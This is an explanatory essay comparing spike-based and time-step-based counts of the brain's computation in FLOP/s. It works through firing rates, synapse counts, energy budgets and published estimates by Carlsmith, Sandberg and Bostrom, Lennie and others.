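# Counting the brain's computation by spikes or by time steps

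## Spikes, synapses and time steps: how the two counts differ

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Published estimates for the brain vary widely. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings) gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the model has to include. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still called the requirement radically uncertain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

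Most of that spread reflects ignorance about biology, but part of it comes from how operations are counted. Many estimates multiply the number of synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, by a rate. Some authors use the rate at which signals arrive at a synapse, while others use the number of time steps in each simulated second. With the same number of synapses, and one operation counted per synapse for each signal or time step, the first method gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second and the second gives 10^17 to 10^18.

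In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. The builder can work out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of the steel, but not the smallest number that would, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear meaning. Similarly, an estimate drawn from the brain's mechanisms gives a sufficient amount of computation, and it does not require the brain to perform anything resembling a FLOP. The estimate also leaves out memory and communication, which Carlsmith assumes are adequate, although in practice they often run out first.

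Carlsmith wanted the number to help forecast when AI systems might match human performance. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that earlier attempts to predict how many digital minds there will be also relied on numbers of basic operations.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its output away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms such as sodium and potassium different inside and outside the cell. This difference produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage makes a brief jump called a spike.

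The spike runs down the axon to its endings, most of which lie against the dendrites of other neurons. Each meeting point is a synapse. When the spike arrives, calcium enters the axon's ending and can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other side. The receptors open ion channels, which moves the receiving neuron's membrane potential slightly up or down. Modellers summarise the expected size and direction of this change in a single number, the synaptic weight.

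A spike does not always release transmitter at a synapse. The chance of release is below one in ten at some release sites and above nine in ten at others. For counting, a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not any transmitter comes out.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse requires one addition, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. Carlsmith bases his low-end estimate of one FLOP per synaptic event on this model. His high-end estimate of 100 FLOPs leaves room for complications such as the gradual rise and fall of the response. Another computation, the firing decision, then determines from the receiving neuron's inputs whether and when it spikes. Depending on the model, this takes anywhere from a few operations to very many.

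The standard figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion, which Carlsmith rounds up to 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and showed that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. The only other whole-brain study he found used the same method on five elderly women and gives 61 to 73 billion. He found no good explanation for the disagreement. It hardly matters here, since 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two and every other quantity involved is rougher than that.

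Synapses are harder to count. Carlsmith gives 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron on average, and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, list the human total as "TBD". Synapse density provides a crude check on the total. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one region of human cortex, the medial entorhinal cortex, and cites 0.49 for another. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes the equivalent of 0.66. The whole brain occupies 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' summary. If all of it were as dense as cortex, it would contain between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

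The real number is probably lower, because much of that volume is white matter, which consists mainly of axons and has few synapses. But cortex may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, because it contains only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The check therefore makes a total far above 10^15 look unlikely, but it does not narrow the range much.

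### One formula for three accountings

For people who simulate networks of neurons, how to count computation is a practical question about running time. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, divides the algorithms into two families. A clock-driven simulation updates every neuron at every time step, while an event-driven simulation updates a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. The paper also estimates the minimum amount of work. If N neurons have an average of p synapses each and fire at an average rate F, one second of biological time contains N × p × F spike transmissions, and a good algorithm should need not much more than a constant multiple of that number. With 10^11 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second, the minimum is 10^14 to 10^15 transmissions. This covers only communication by spikes, and the direct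 electrical connections that some brain cells also have could raise it considerably.

Brette and colleagues write the cost of a clock-driven simulation as a sum of two parts, one for updating neurons and one for delivering spikes. Adding a third part, for synapses that the program also updates at every tick, gives a formula general enough for all the estimates at issue:

cost per second = (synapses × firing rate × cost per event) + (synapses ÷ time step × cost per synapse step) + (neurons ÷ time step × cost per neuron step)

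The firing rate here is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, in hertz (Hz). The time step is the interval between updates, typically 0.1 to 1 millisecond. Dividing by the time step is the same as multiplying by the number of updates per second, which is 1,000 for a step of 1 millisecond and 10,000 for a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

Event-driven accounting includes only the first term. A neuron may still need updating, but only when a spike reaches it, and the computation per event includes that update. Time-stepped accounting includes only the second and third terms, because whatever a spike does at a synapse happens within a time step for which that synapse has already been counted. Mixed accounting includes the first and third terms, so it counts synapses only when spikes arrive but counts neurons at every time step.

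Names such as "clock-driven" can mislead, because a simulator with a clock does not necessarily update every synapse at every tick. The clock-driven formula in Brette and colleagues' review counts neuron updates and spike deliveries but has no separate term for idle synapses, so it mixes the two ways of counting. The 2009 cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM, which Carlsmith cites as a contrast to the time-stepped approach, also worked this way.

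Strictly, the firing rate in the first term should be averaged over synapses, not neurons. If the neurons with the most outgoing synapses also fired the most, multiplying neurons' average firing rate by their average number of synapses would give too few events. The estimates discussed here ignore this, which is reasonable while the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### The ratio

If the neuron on the sending side of a synapse fires once in a second, event-driven accounting counts one operation at that synapse. In a simulation with 1-millisecond steps, time-stepped accounting counts 1,000 operations, one for each step, including the 999 in which no spike arrives.

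The same holds for any number of synapses. Divide the second term of the formula by the first and set the cost per synapse step equal to the cost per event. The synapse count cancels, the costs cancel, and what remains is

time-stepped synapse cost ÷ event-driven synapse cost = 1 ÷ (firing rate × time step)

The average firing rate multiplied by the step length gives the average number of spikes per synapse per step. At 1 Hz and 1 millisecond this is 0.001, so the time-stepped count is 1,000 times the event-driven count. For 10^14 synapses, event-driven accounting gives 10^14 operations per second and time-stepped accounting gives 10^17. For 10^15 synapses, the figures are 10^15 and 10^18. A better count of synapses would change both totals by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same.

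The difference between the two counts depends on the firing rate and the time step. The table gives synapse operations per second, assuming one operation per event or per time step. The low end of each range assumes 10^14 synapses, and the high end assumes 10^15.

| Mean firing rate | Event-driven total | Time-stepped total, 1 ms | Ratio at 1 ms | Time-stepped total, 0.1 ms | Ratio at 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
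| 0.1 Hz | 10^13–10^14 | 10^17–10^18 | 10,000 | 10^18–10^19 | 100,000 |
| 1 Hz | 10^14–10^15 | 10^17–10^18 | 1,000 | 10^18–10^19 | 10,000 |
| 10 Hz | 10^15–10^16 | 10^17–10^18 | 100 | 10^18–10^19 | 1,000 |
| 100 Hz | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 | 10 | 10^18–10^19 | 100 |

These rates are working values. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, while several older estimates assumed rates nearer 100 Hz. The event-driven total changes with the firing rate but not with the length of the time step. The reverse is true of the time-stepped total, which would be the same for a brain in deep silence as for one in a seizure. The two totals are equal only when every synapse receives a spike at every step, which would require a firing rate of 1,000 Hz with 1-millisecond steps.

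The usual headline ranges, 10^13 to 10^15 for spikes and 10^17 to 10^18 for time steps, obscure the difference a little. Their nearest ends are a factor of 100 apart and their farthest ends a factor of 100,000, but both comparisons assume a different number of synapses for each count. With the same number of synapses and Carlsmith's rates, the gap at 1 millisecond is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

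The two columns differ because of what Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption", that a synapse needs no compute budget for time steps when it could have received a spike but did not. A spike is all or nothing, so a program that visits every synapse at every step multiplies the weight by one if a spike arrived and by zero if none did, then adds the result. Adding zero changes nothing, so Carlsmith leaves out the steps without spikes as long as the weight stays fixed between spikes. He treats learning, which changes the weights, separately. He says that if he is wrong about the steps without spikes, budgets could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

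### Unequal costs, and the neurons

The ratio of 1,000 assumes that a synapse step and an event take the same number of FLOPs, which may not be true. In general, the ratio has to be multiplied by the FLOPs per synapse step divided by the FLOPs per event. If an event takes 100 FLOPs, Carlsmith's high-end figure, because it includes everything that follows from the spike, and an idle step takes one, the gap at a firing rate of 1 Hz and a time step of 1 millisecond falls from 1,000 to 10.

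The third term, for neurons, is negligible under time-stepped accounting if a neuron step and a synapse step take equal computation. Updating 10^11 neurons every millisecond makes 10^14 neuron steps per second, against 10^17 to 10^18 synapse steps. Under mixed accounting, the synapse total drops to 10^14 to 10^15, which is comparable to the neuron total. The neuron total doesn't drop with it because each neuron pools the input of all its synapses. At 1 Hz, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 spikes a second, or an average of ten per millisecond, even though each synapse is silent 99.9% of the time.

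Brette and colleagues work through this case with a shorter time step. If neurons fire at 1 Hz and have 10,000 synapses each, a neuron receives an average of one spike per 0.1-millisecond step, so the program performs as many neuron updates as spike deliveries. Since an update usually takes more computation than a delivery, they expect updates to account for most of the computation.

This also limits how much a simulation gains by treating only its synapses as event-driven. A simulation might have 10^15 synapses, 10^11 neurons, a firing rate of 1 Hz and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, with one operation for each synaptic event and each synapse step. If a neuron step also takes one operation, moving from time-stepped to mixed accounting cuts the total about 5,000-fold. If a neuron step takes 100 operations, the cut is only about 100-fold, because neuron steps then account for nearly all the remaining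 operations. Zanichelli and colleagues, who take 0.1 milliseconds as the typical step, report savings of "a couple" to "a few" orders of magnitude from event-driven methods. This arithmetic makes savings of that size plausible, and in their more detailed scenario the neurons are still updated at every time step.

Both methods can produce the same total, so the total alone isn't enough to identify which was used. The top of Carlsmith's event-driven range for synaptic transmission is 10^17 FLOP/s, based on 10^15 synapses, 1 Hz and 100 FLOPs per event. Time-stepped accounting gives the same figure with 10^14 synapses, 1-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) quotes 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but its explanation of the range doesn't use time steps. Spikes crossing synapses give the low end, and adding signal processing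 within dendrites, then slower chemical signalling, raises the figure.

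## Event-driven accounting: charging a synapse only when a spike arrives

A brain model can skip synapses that aren't receiving a spike without losing accuracy, provided that nothing at a synapse needs computing between spikes. Most other shortcuts, such as ignoring the shape of a neuron's dendrites, make the model less accurate.

This reasoning suits Carlsmith's question because he is looking for a sufficient number of FLOP/s, so he needs only one method that skips silent synapses, even if other methods waste computation on them. Artificial neural networks have a similar problem, since some units output zero and a program may multiply by those zeros anyway. Carlsmith points to new chip designs that try to avoid this. He considers the waste "more like an engineering challenge" than a basic feature of how the brain performs tasks, so he adopts the sparse FLOPs assumption.

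### From one FLOP per spike to a range for the whole brain

Carlsmith's low figure of one FLOP per synaptic event covers a single addition. The number of FLOPs per spike should be lower than the two an artificial neural network uses to multiply each input by a weight and add the result, because that input resembles a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey. The addition also doesn't have to be precise. Carlsmith cites estimates of 6 to 7 bits of resolution for a neuron's membrane potential and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse, and he guesses that 8 bits would be enough, compared with 32 for a standard FLOP.

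Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs is less principled. Forty of them come from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of the computation needed to model the gradual opening and closing of ion channels after a spike. The rest is a margin for whatever the simple model omits, including the randomness of transmitter release. One of Carlsmith's advisers, Paul Christiano, thought a program could imitate that randomness with little computation, while the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain uses it in more complicated ways.

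With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses each second, 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is the same, although it also covers learning, firing decisions and other signalling in the brain. For learning, he allows up to another 100 FLOPs per spike, and possibly less than one because many of the changes are slow. For firing decisions, he gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s from neuron models whose computation he counts at every time step, so his total combines counting by spikes with counting by time steps. He expects other signalling to add little. Adding the three ranges would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he considers misleadingly precise for such rough numbers. He began with one FLOP per spike and then looked at what allowing 10 to 100 times as many would cover.

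Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also gives probabilities for a narrower question, the minimum needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. He puts 15% below 10^13 FLOP/s, 30% between 10^13 and 10^15, 30% between 10^15 and 10^17, 20% between 10^17 and 10^21, and 5% above that. These figures assume a computer that can skip idle synapses. Even so, he puts 20% on the range from 10^17 to 10^21 partly because something important might happen at synapses at every time step.

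Carlsmith says that the choice to budget by spikes "is doing a lot of work" when he lists ways his range could be too low. The top of his range only reaches the lowest time-stepped figure. He allows a factor of 100 for everything he might have missed at a synapse, but budgeting by spikes lowers the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so the allowance is too small to make up the difference if the sparse FLOPs assumption fails.

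### Earlier estimates and their firing rates

Carlsmith found that counting spikes at synapses is the most common method in published estimates of the brain's computing power. The totals run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. He attributes the variation mainly to different synapse counts and firing rates. He also warns that the estimates don't support one another much, since they would all fail if the method were wrong.

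Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second, citing a neuroscience textbook, and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. He also made an estimate that doesn't require a firing rate. By his calculation, a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre along an insulated axon. If the brain uses 10 watts for impulses, they can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second.

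Merkle converted distance into synapses using the time a person takes to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, and it travels about 100 millimetres. He concluded that impulses cross one synapse per millimetre, which makes the limit 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Averaged over 10^15 synapses, that is 2 Hz per synapse, a fifth of the rate in his first estimate.

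A year later, the engineer Carver Mead also used a rate of ten per second in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, to compare the brain's energy efficiency with that of digital chips. Carlsmith quotes him as giving 10^16 synapses and 10^16 operations per second, and notes that something must be wrong, since ten pulses per second at each of 10^16 synapses would make 10^17 operations per second. A count of 10^15 synapses would fit Mead's total. Mead divided the brain's few watts by 10^16 operations per second and concluded that the brain was a billion times more efficient than the digital technology of 1990. That comparison also depends on the firing rate, because a lower rate would mean fewer operations for the same power.

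In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed a much higher rate of 100 signals per second. He multiplied this by 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith quotes Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which used 10^14 connections at 200 calculations per second each, and Max Tegmark's 2017 estimate, which used 10^15 connections and one spike per second.

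The table shows what happens if all five use a rate of 1 Hz. It assumes that Mead meant 10^15 synapses.

| Estimate | Synapses | Assumed rate | Operations per spike | Total per second | Total at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 Hz | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^15 | 10 Hz | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 Hz | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
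| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 Hz | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 Hz | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The highest of the original totals is 250 times the lowest. If all the estimates use the same firing rate, the factor falls to 25, and most of the remaining difference comes from Kurzweil's low synapse count. The other four estimates differ by a factor of 2.5.

At the higher firing rates, the two methods give similar counts. Counting one operation per millisecond for each of Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would give 5 × 10^17 operations per second, only twice his spike-based figure. In a note to his estimate, he says that 100 Hz corresponds to a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, and that an unoptimised simulation with 1-millisecond steps would need ten times as many operations. He is treating the firing rate as the rate at which a simulation updates its synapses. The two rates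 are the same for a synapse that receives 100 spikes a second, since a simulation with 10-millisecond steps also updates it 100 times a second. But that simulation would still make 100 updates a second for a synapse that receives only one spike in that time.

Kurzweil's rate has a similar origin. In a later, 2005 version of his estimate, he assumed that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 operations per second. This is a limit on how fast a connection can work, and it gives little information about how often spikes arrive.

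### Charging firing decisions by the spike

Sarpeshkar applied event-driven accounting to neurons as well as synapses. His 2010 estimate, as quoted by Carlsmith, uses 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of 5 Hz, which gives 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. For each event, Sarpeshkar counted one FLOP for multiplying by the synaptic weight, 40 for the response over the next 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 for learning. At about 50 FLOPs per event, the synapses need 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he presented as a lower bound.

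For the firing decision, he seems to have used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that produce a spike. His figure of 1,200 FLOPs covers running that model for one millisecond. As Carlsmith reads him, he counted these FLOPs only when a neuron fires. With 10^11 neurons firing at 5 Hz, firing decisions then need 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1% of the synaptic total.

If the same computation has to run every millisecond, each neuron performs it 1,000 times a second instead of five. Firing decisions then need 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, twice as much as the synapses, and the overall total triples to 1.8 × 10^17. The increase would be smaller with fewer neurons. In 1997, Sarpeshkar used the same synapse count for the cortex alone, which has roughly 2 × 10^10 neurons. With that many neurons, computing firing decisions every millisecond takes 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and raises the total by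 40%. Counting firing decisions only when a neuron spikes is a stronger assumption than skipping silent synapses, because a neuron that stays silent may still be receiving input, and something has to determine that it doesn't fire.

Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, gives the brain's energy use as about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per FLOP and cites his 2010 work. Multiplying this by 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s gives 12 watts, about what one would expect for a brain. He probably obtained the energy figure by dividing the brain's power by his count of operations. If so, the figure depends on the 5 Hz as much as the count does, and the match is not independent support for the count.

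### How often neurons fire

An event-driven total is proportional to the average firing rate, so an error in the rate changes the total by the same factor. At 10 Hz instead of 1 Hz, Carlsmith's high-end estimate for synapses would rise from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, the same as counting one FLOP per millisecond for each of his 10^15 synapses.

Recordings from living animals usually give firing rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz, with Anthony Zador at the bottom of that range and Konrad Kording near the top. Neurons can fire much faster, though, and Carlsmith cites measurements from slices of human cortex in which some cells reached an average of 338 spikes per second.

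These recordings probably overstate the average, because researchers locate neurons with an electrode by detecting their spikes and can easily miss those that rarely fire. Carlsmith quotes a 2012 review by Barth and Poulet, which concluded that traditional recordings may have strongly favoured the most active cells. He also cites a 2005 estimate by Shoham and colleagues that more than 90% of neurons in the cat primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense. If electrodes found only the active tenth of a population and those cells averaged 3 Hz, the true average could be as low as 0.3 Hz.

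Measuring energy use avoids this problem because the tissue's total consumption includes that of silent neurons. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how many spikes the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy to sustain. He measured energy in molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, and scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's earlier analysis of the rat brain to account for the longer axons and more numerous synapses of human neurons.

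He estimates that an average neuron in the human neocortex makes 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. The receiving neurons' responses use 1.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike. Carrying the spike along 100 millimetres of axon and through the dendrites uses another 9.2 × 10^8, and releasing and recycling transmitter uses 2.1 × 10^8. The total is about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules, 3.3 times as much as in a rat.

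Measurements of glucose consumption imply that the neocortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute. Lennie assigned half of that, 1.7 × 10^21, to the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes. Most of this pumping happens whether or not neurons fire, because it maintains the resting voltage of neurons and of glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Lennie estimated that this maintenance uses 1.3 × 10^21 molecules per minute, leaving 3.9 × 10^20 for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause. Reversing the flows from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules. Divided among 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, the remaining energy supports an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

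The subtraction is the weak point, because the energy for spikes is a small difference between two larger quantities, neither of which Lennie knew exactly. Most single sources of error would not change the result much, though Lennie wrote that none would. For example, the rate would fall to 0.12 Hz if only 20% of synapses failed and rise to 0.24 Hz if 80% failed. The pumps' share of energy has a larger effect. Published values range from 40%, which lowers his sustainable rate to 0.02 Hz, to 60%, which raises it to 0.30 Hz. Lennie also suspected he might have set the resting energy use too low, in which case the true rate would be lower still.

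The upper limit is firmer. Lennie combined several assumptions that each allow more spikes, including less energy per spike, higher glucose consumption and a 60% share for the pumps, and still reached only 0.94 Hz. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz in the neocortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 Hz would use more than the whole body. At 100 Hz, the rate Bostrom assumed for the entire brain, the neocortex would use 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what the body consumes.

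Neurons can fire in fast bursts even if their average rate is low. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal and calculated that one neuron in 312 could produce one at any moment if all the others stayed silent. The visual cortex may have a higher average rate. Its glucose consumption rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a flickering display, which would provide enough energy for an average of 0.8 Hz if its neurons were silent at rest. But 230 cells recorded in lightly anaesthetised macaques fired at an average of 3 Hz at rest, and from that rate the same increase would bring them to 5 Hz. Lennie thought the lower figure more probable because active cells are the easiest to find.

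His figures of 0.16 Hz and 17,500 synapses per neuron also imply about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second in the neocortex. Counting an update at each synapse every millisecond would instead give 3 × 10^17 updates per second, about 6,000 times as many.

The energy per event suggests that the top of Carlsmith's range is too high. With Carlsmith's value for the energy released by an ATP molecule, Lennie's spike uses about 1.5 × 10^-14 joules for each synapse it reaches. If events used the same energy throughout the brain, 10^15 of them per second would take 15 watts, most of the brain's roughly 20. Carlsmith suggests in an endnote that the energy budget might rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate. In Lennie's breakdown, about 60% of a spike's energy is used at synapses, so neurons with more synapses can fire fewer spikes on the same energy budget.

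Merkle's estimate of the energy used per synaptic event holds up better than the method he used to reach it. He assumed one synapse per millimetre of axon, whereas Lennie's figures imply about 175, but he also left out the energy used on the receiving side. These errors partly cancel, and his figure for energy per synapse is about a third of Lennie's. The two differ more on power, since Merkle allotted 10 watts to impulses across the brain, whereas Lennie's budget leaves less than one watt for spikes in the neocortex.

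Carlsmith gives the energy evidence the most weight and uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz for the whole brain. He says he wouldn't be very surprised by an average below 0.1 Hz, and considers 10 Hz possible but less likely. The main difficulty is that Lennie's calculation covers only the neocortex, which contains about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Silent cells don't seem to be common everywhere, since Shoham and colleagues named the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, as an exception. A higher rate outside the neocortex would raise the whole-brain average, although the brain's 20 watts also limits how often those neurons can fire.

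Firing rates may also be lower in humans than in the animals that supply most of the recordings. Lennie noted that human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, while each human spike uses more than three times as much energy as a rat spike. Energy estimates are therefore more useful for ruling out high average rates than for determining the true average. If the average is below 2 Hz, counting spikes gives at least 500 times fewer synaptic operations than counting milliseconds.

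## Time-stepped accounting: charging every synapse at every time step

A synapse keeps changing after a spike has passed. The ion channels that the transmitter opened close, and the sending neuron replaces the transmitter it used. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a common model of such short-term changes, the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each spike depletes a synapse's pool of resources, which then gradually recovers. More detailed models follow receptors as they switch between closed, open and desensitised states. All these quantities have a value at every moment, and time-stepped accounting counts the computation needed to update them at every step, whether or not a spike arrives.

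The main reason for such a budget is that we don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central, unresolved question. Carlsmith points to intricate molecular machinery at synapses that biologists still understand poorly. Some of it may only maintain the synaptic weight, but some may affect signalling.

Neuroscientists' failure to find a use for a process is also weak evidence that it has none. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, whose workings they could observe and alter at will. The methods found structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm,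 told Carlsmith that no model yet captures even half of its behaviour. (Carlsmith adds that a shortage of FLOP/s doesn't seem to be the main obstacle there.)

Larson thinks that with so much unknown, we should start with the most conservative estimates of computation. Someone who budgets for every synapse at every millisecond doesn't need to know which changes matter, as long as they allow enough computation per step to cover them. Learning makes this approach more attractive, because a synapse may change strength only occasionally, but the chemical variables that determine the change may need updating much more often. Carlsmith calls time steps one of the most salient routes to a higher budget for learning. A learning rule that takes ten FLOPs per synapse per millisecond would need 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s.

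### Sandberg and Bostrom's table

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has the best-known estimates of this kind. They reasoned that most of the computation would go to the most numerous parts of a model, which are the synapses or, in more detailed models, the small compartments that make up each simulated neuron. For eight levels of detail, they listed the number of entities, the FLOPs per entity and the time steps per second, and gave a total. The table below shows five of these levels, with the product of the three inputs in the last column.

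| Level of detail | Entities | FLOPs per entity | Steps per second | Printed total, FLOP/s | Product of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| Metabolome (small molecules in cells) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
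| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

Carlsmith correctly noticed that the total for the spiking network is too low for its inputs. Ten FLOPs for each of 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second, is 10^19 FLOP/s. The neurons add only 10^15 FLOP/s, so they can't explain the difference. The electrophysiology total is too high, because it is correct only if a compartment needs 1,000 FLOPs at every 0.1-millisecond step, and the table gives that cost per millisecond.

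The 10^18 doesn't look like a printing error, because Sandberg and Bostrom used it to predict when a suitable computer would cost $1 million. Their dates for commodity computers are 2023 for 10^15 FLOP/s, 2042 for 10^18 and 2068 for 10^22, or a little over six years for each factor of ten. A total of 10^19 would have moved the date for a spiking network to about 2048. The inputs could produce 10^18 if each connection took one FLOP instead of ten, but one FLOP is not enough to update the four state variables that the roadmap's separate memory table lists for each connection. So 10^19 seems closer to what they meant to count.

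If the same ten FLOPs were counted for each of the same connections only when a spike arrives, the total would be 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz.

Sandberg and Bostrom called their figures "quite debatable", but thought a tenfold error mattered little because it would shift their dates by only about five years. They also wrote that algorithmic shortcuts might drastically reduce the work of updating. Even so, 10^18 became something like a lower limit for people interested in brain emulation. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that the necessary detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in the printed totals. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were probably not representative.

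### Markram's figures and the 2025 estimates

Carlsmith's other example of an expert who counts by time steps is Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent brain. Carlsmith cites a 2012 article that reports Markram's figure of about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain, and a 2018 talk in which Markram put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

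The lower figure, 10^18 FLOP/s, is surprisingly small. Markram's talk assumed 10^15 synapses, so this figure would allow each synapse one FLOP per millisecond, a tenth of what Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a plain spiking network. The higher figure is more than 10^13 times smaller than their total for single molecules. Both describe a simulation at the level of molecules, so that label alone does little to determine the total, which depends on how many things the modeller chooses to follow and how often.

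Zanichelli and colleagues made time-stepped estimates for two models in 2025. The simpler one has neurons that add up their input and leak some of it away, and synapses whose response to a spike rises and falls smoothly. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations and uses Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues use a 0.1-millisecond step, a tenth as long as Sandberg and Bostrom's step for a spiking network, and conclude that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster, but not one more powerful than the top systems built for AI.

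Their web summary puts the human requirement at about 10^19 FLOP/s. It doesn't give the counting method beside the figure, but its numbers for the mouse make it fairly clear that every synapse is counted at every time step. A mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, so it has roughly 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. The summary gives 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for simulating it. If every synapse updates every 0.1 milliseconds, that is two to five FLOPs per update, a reasonable amount for a simple synapse. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, at 1 Hz, it is more than 20,000 FLOPs per spike. Computation for the neurons can't explain the excess, since 70 million of them with five compartments each would need less than a tenth of the total. At two to five FLOPs per update, the human figure implies about 2 × 10^14 to 4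 × 10^14 synapses, which is within the usual range.

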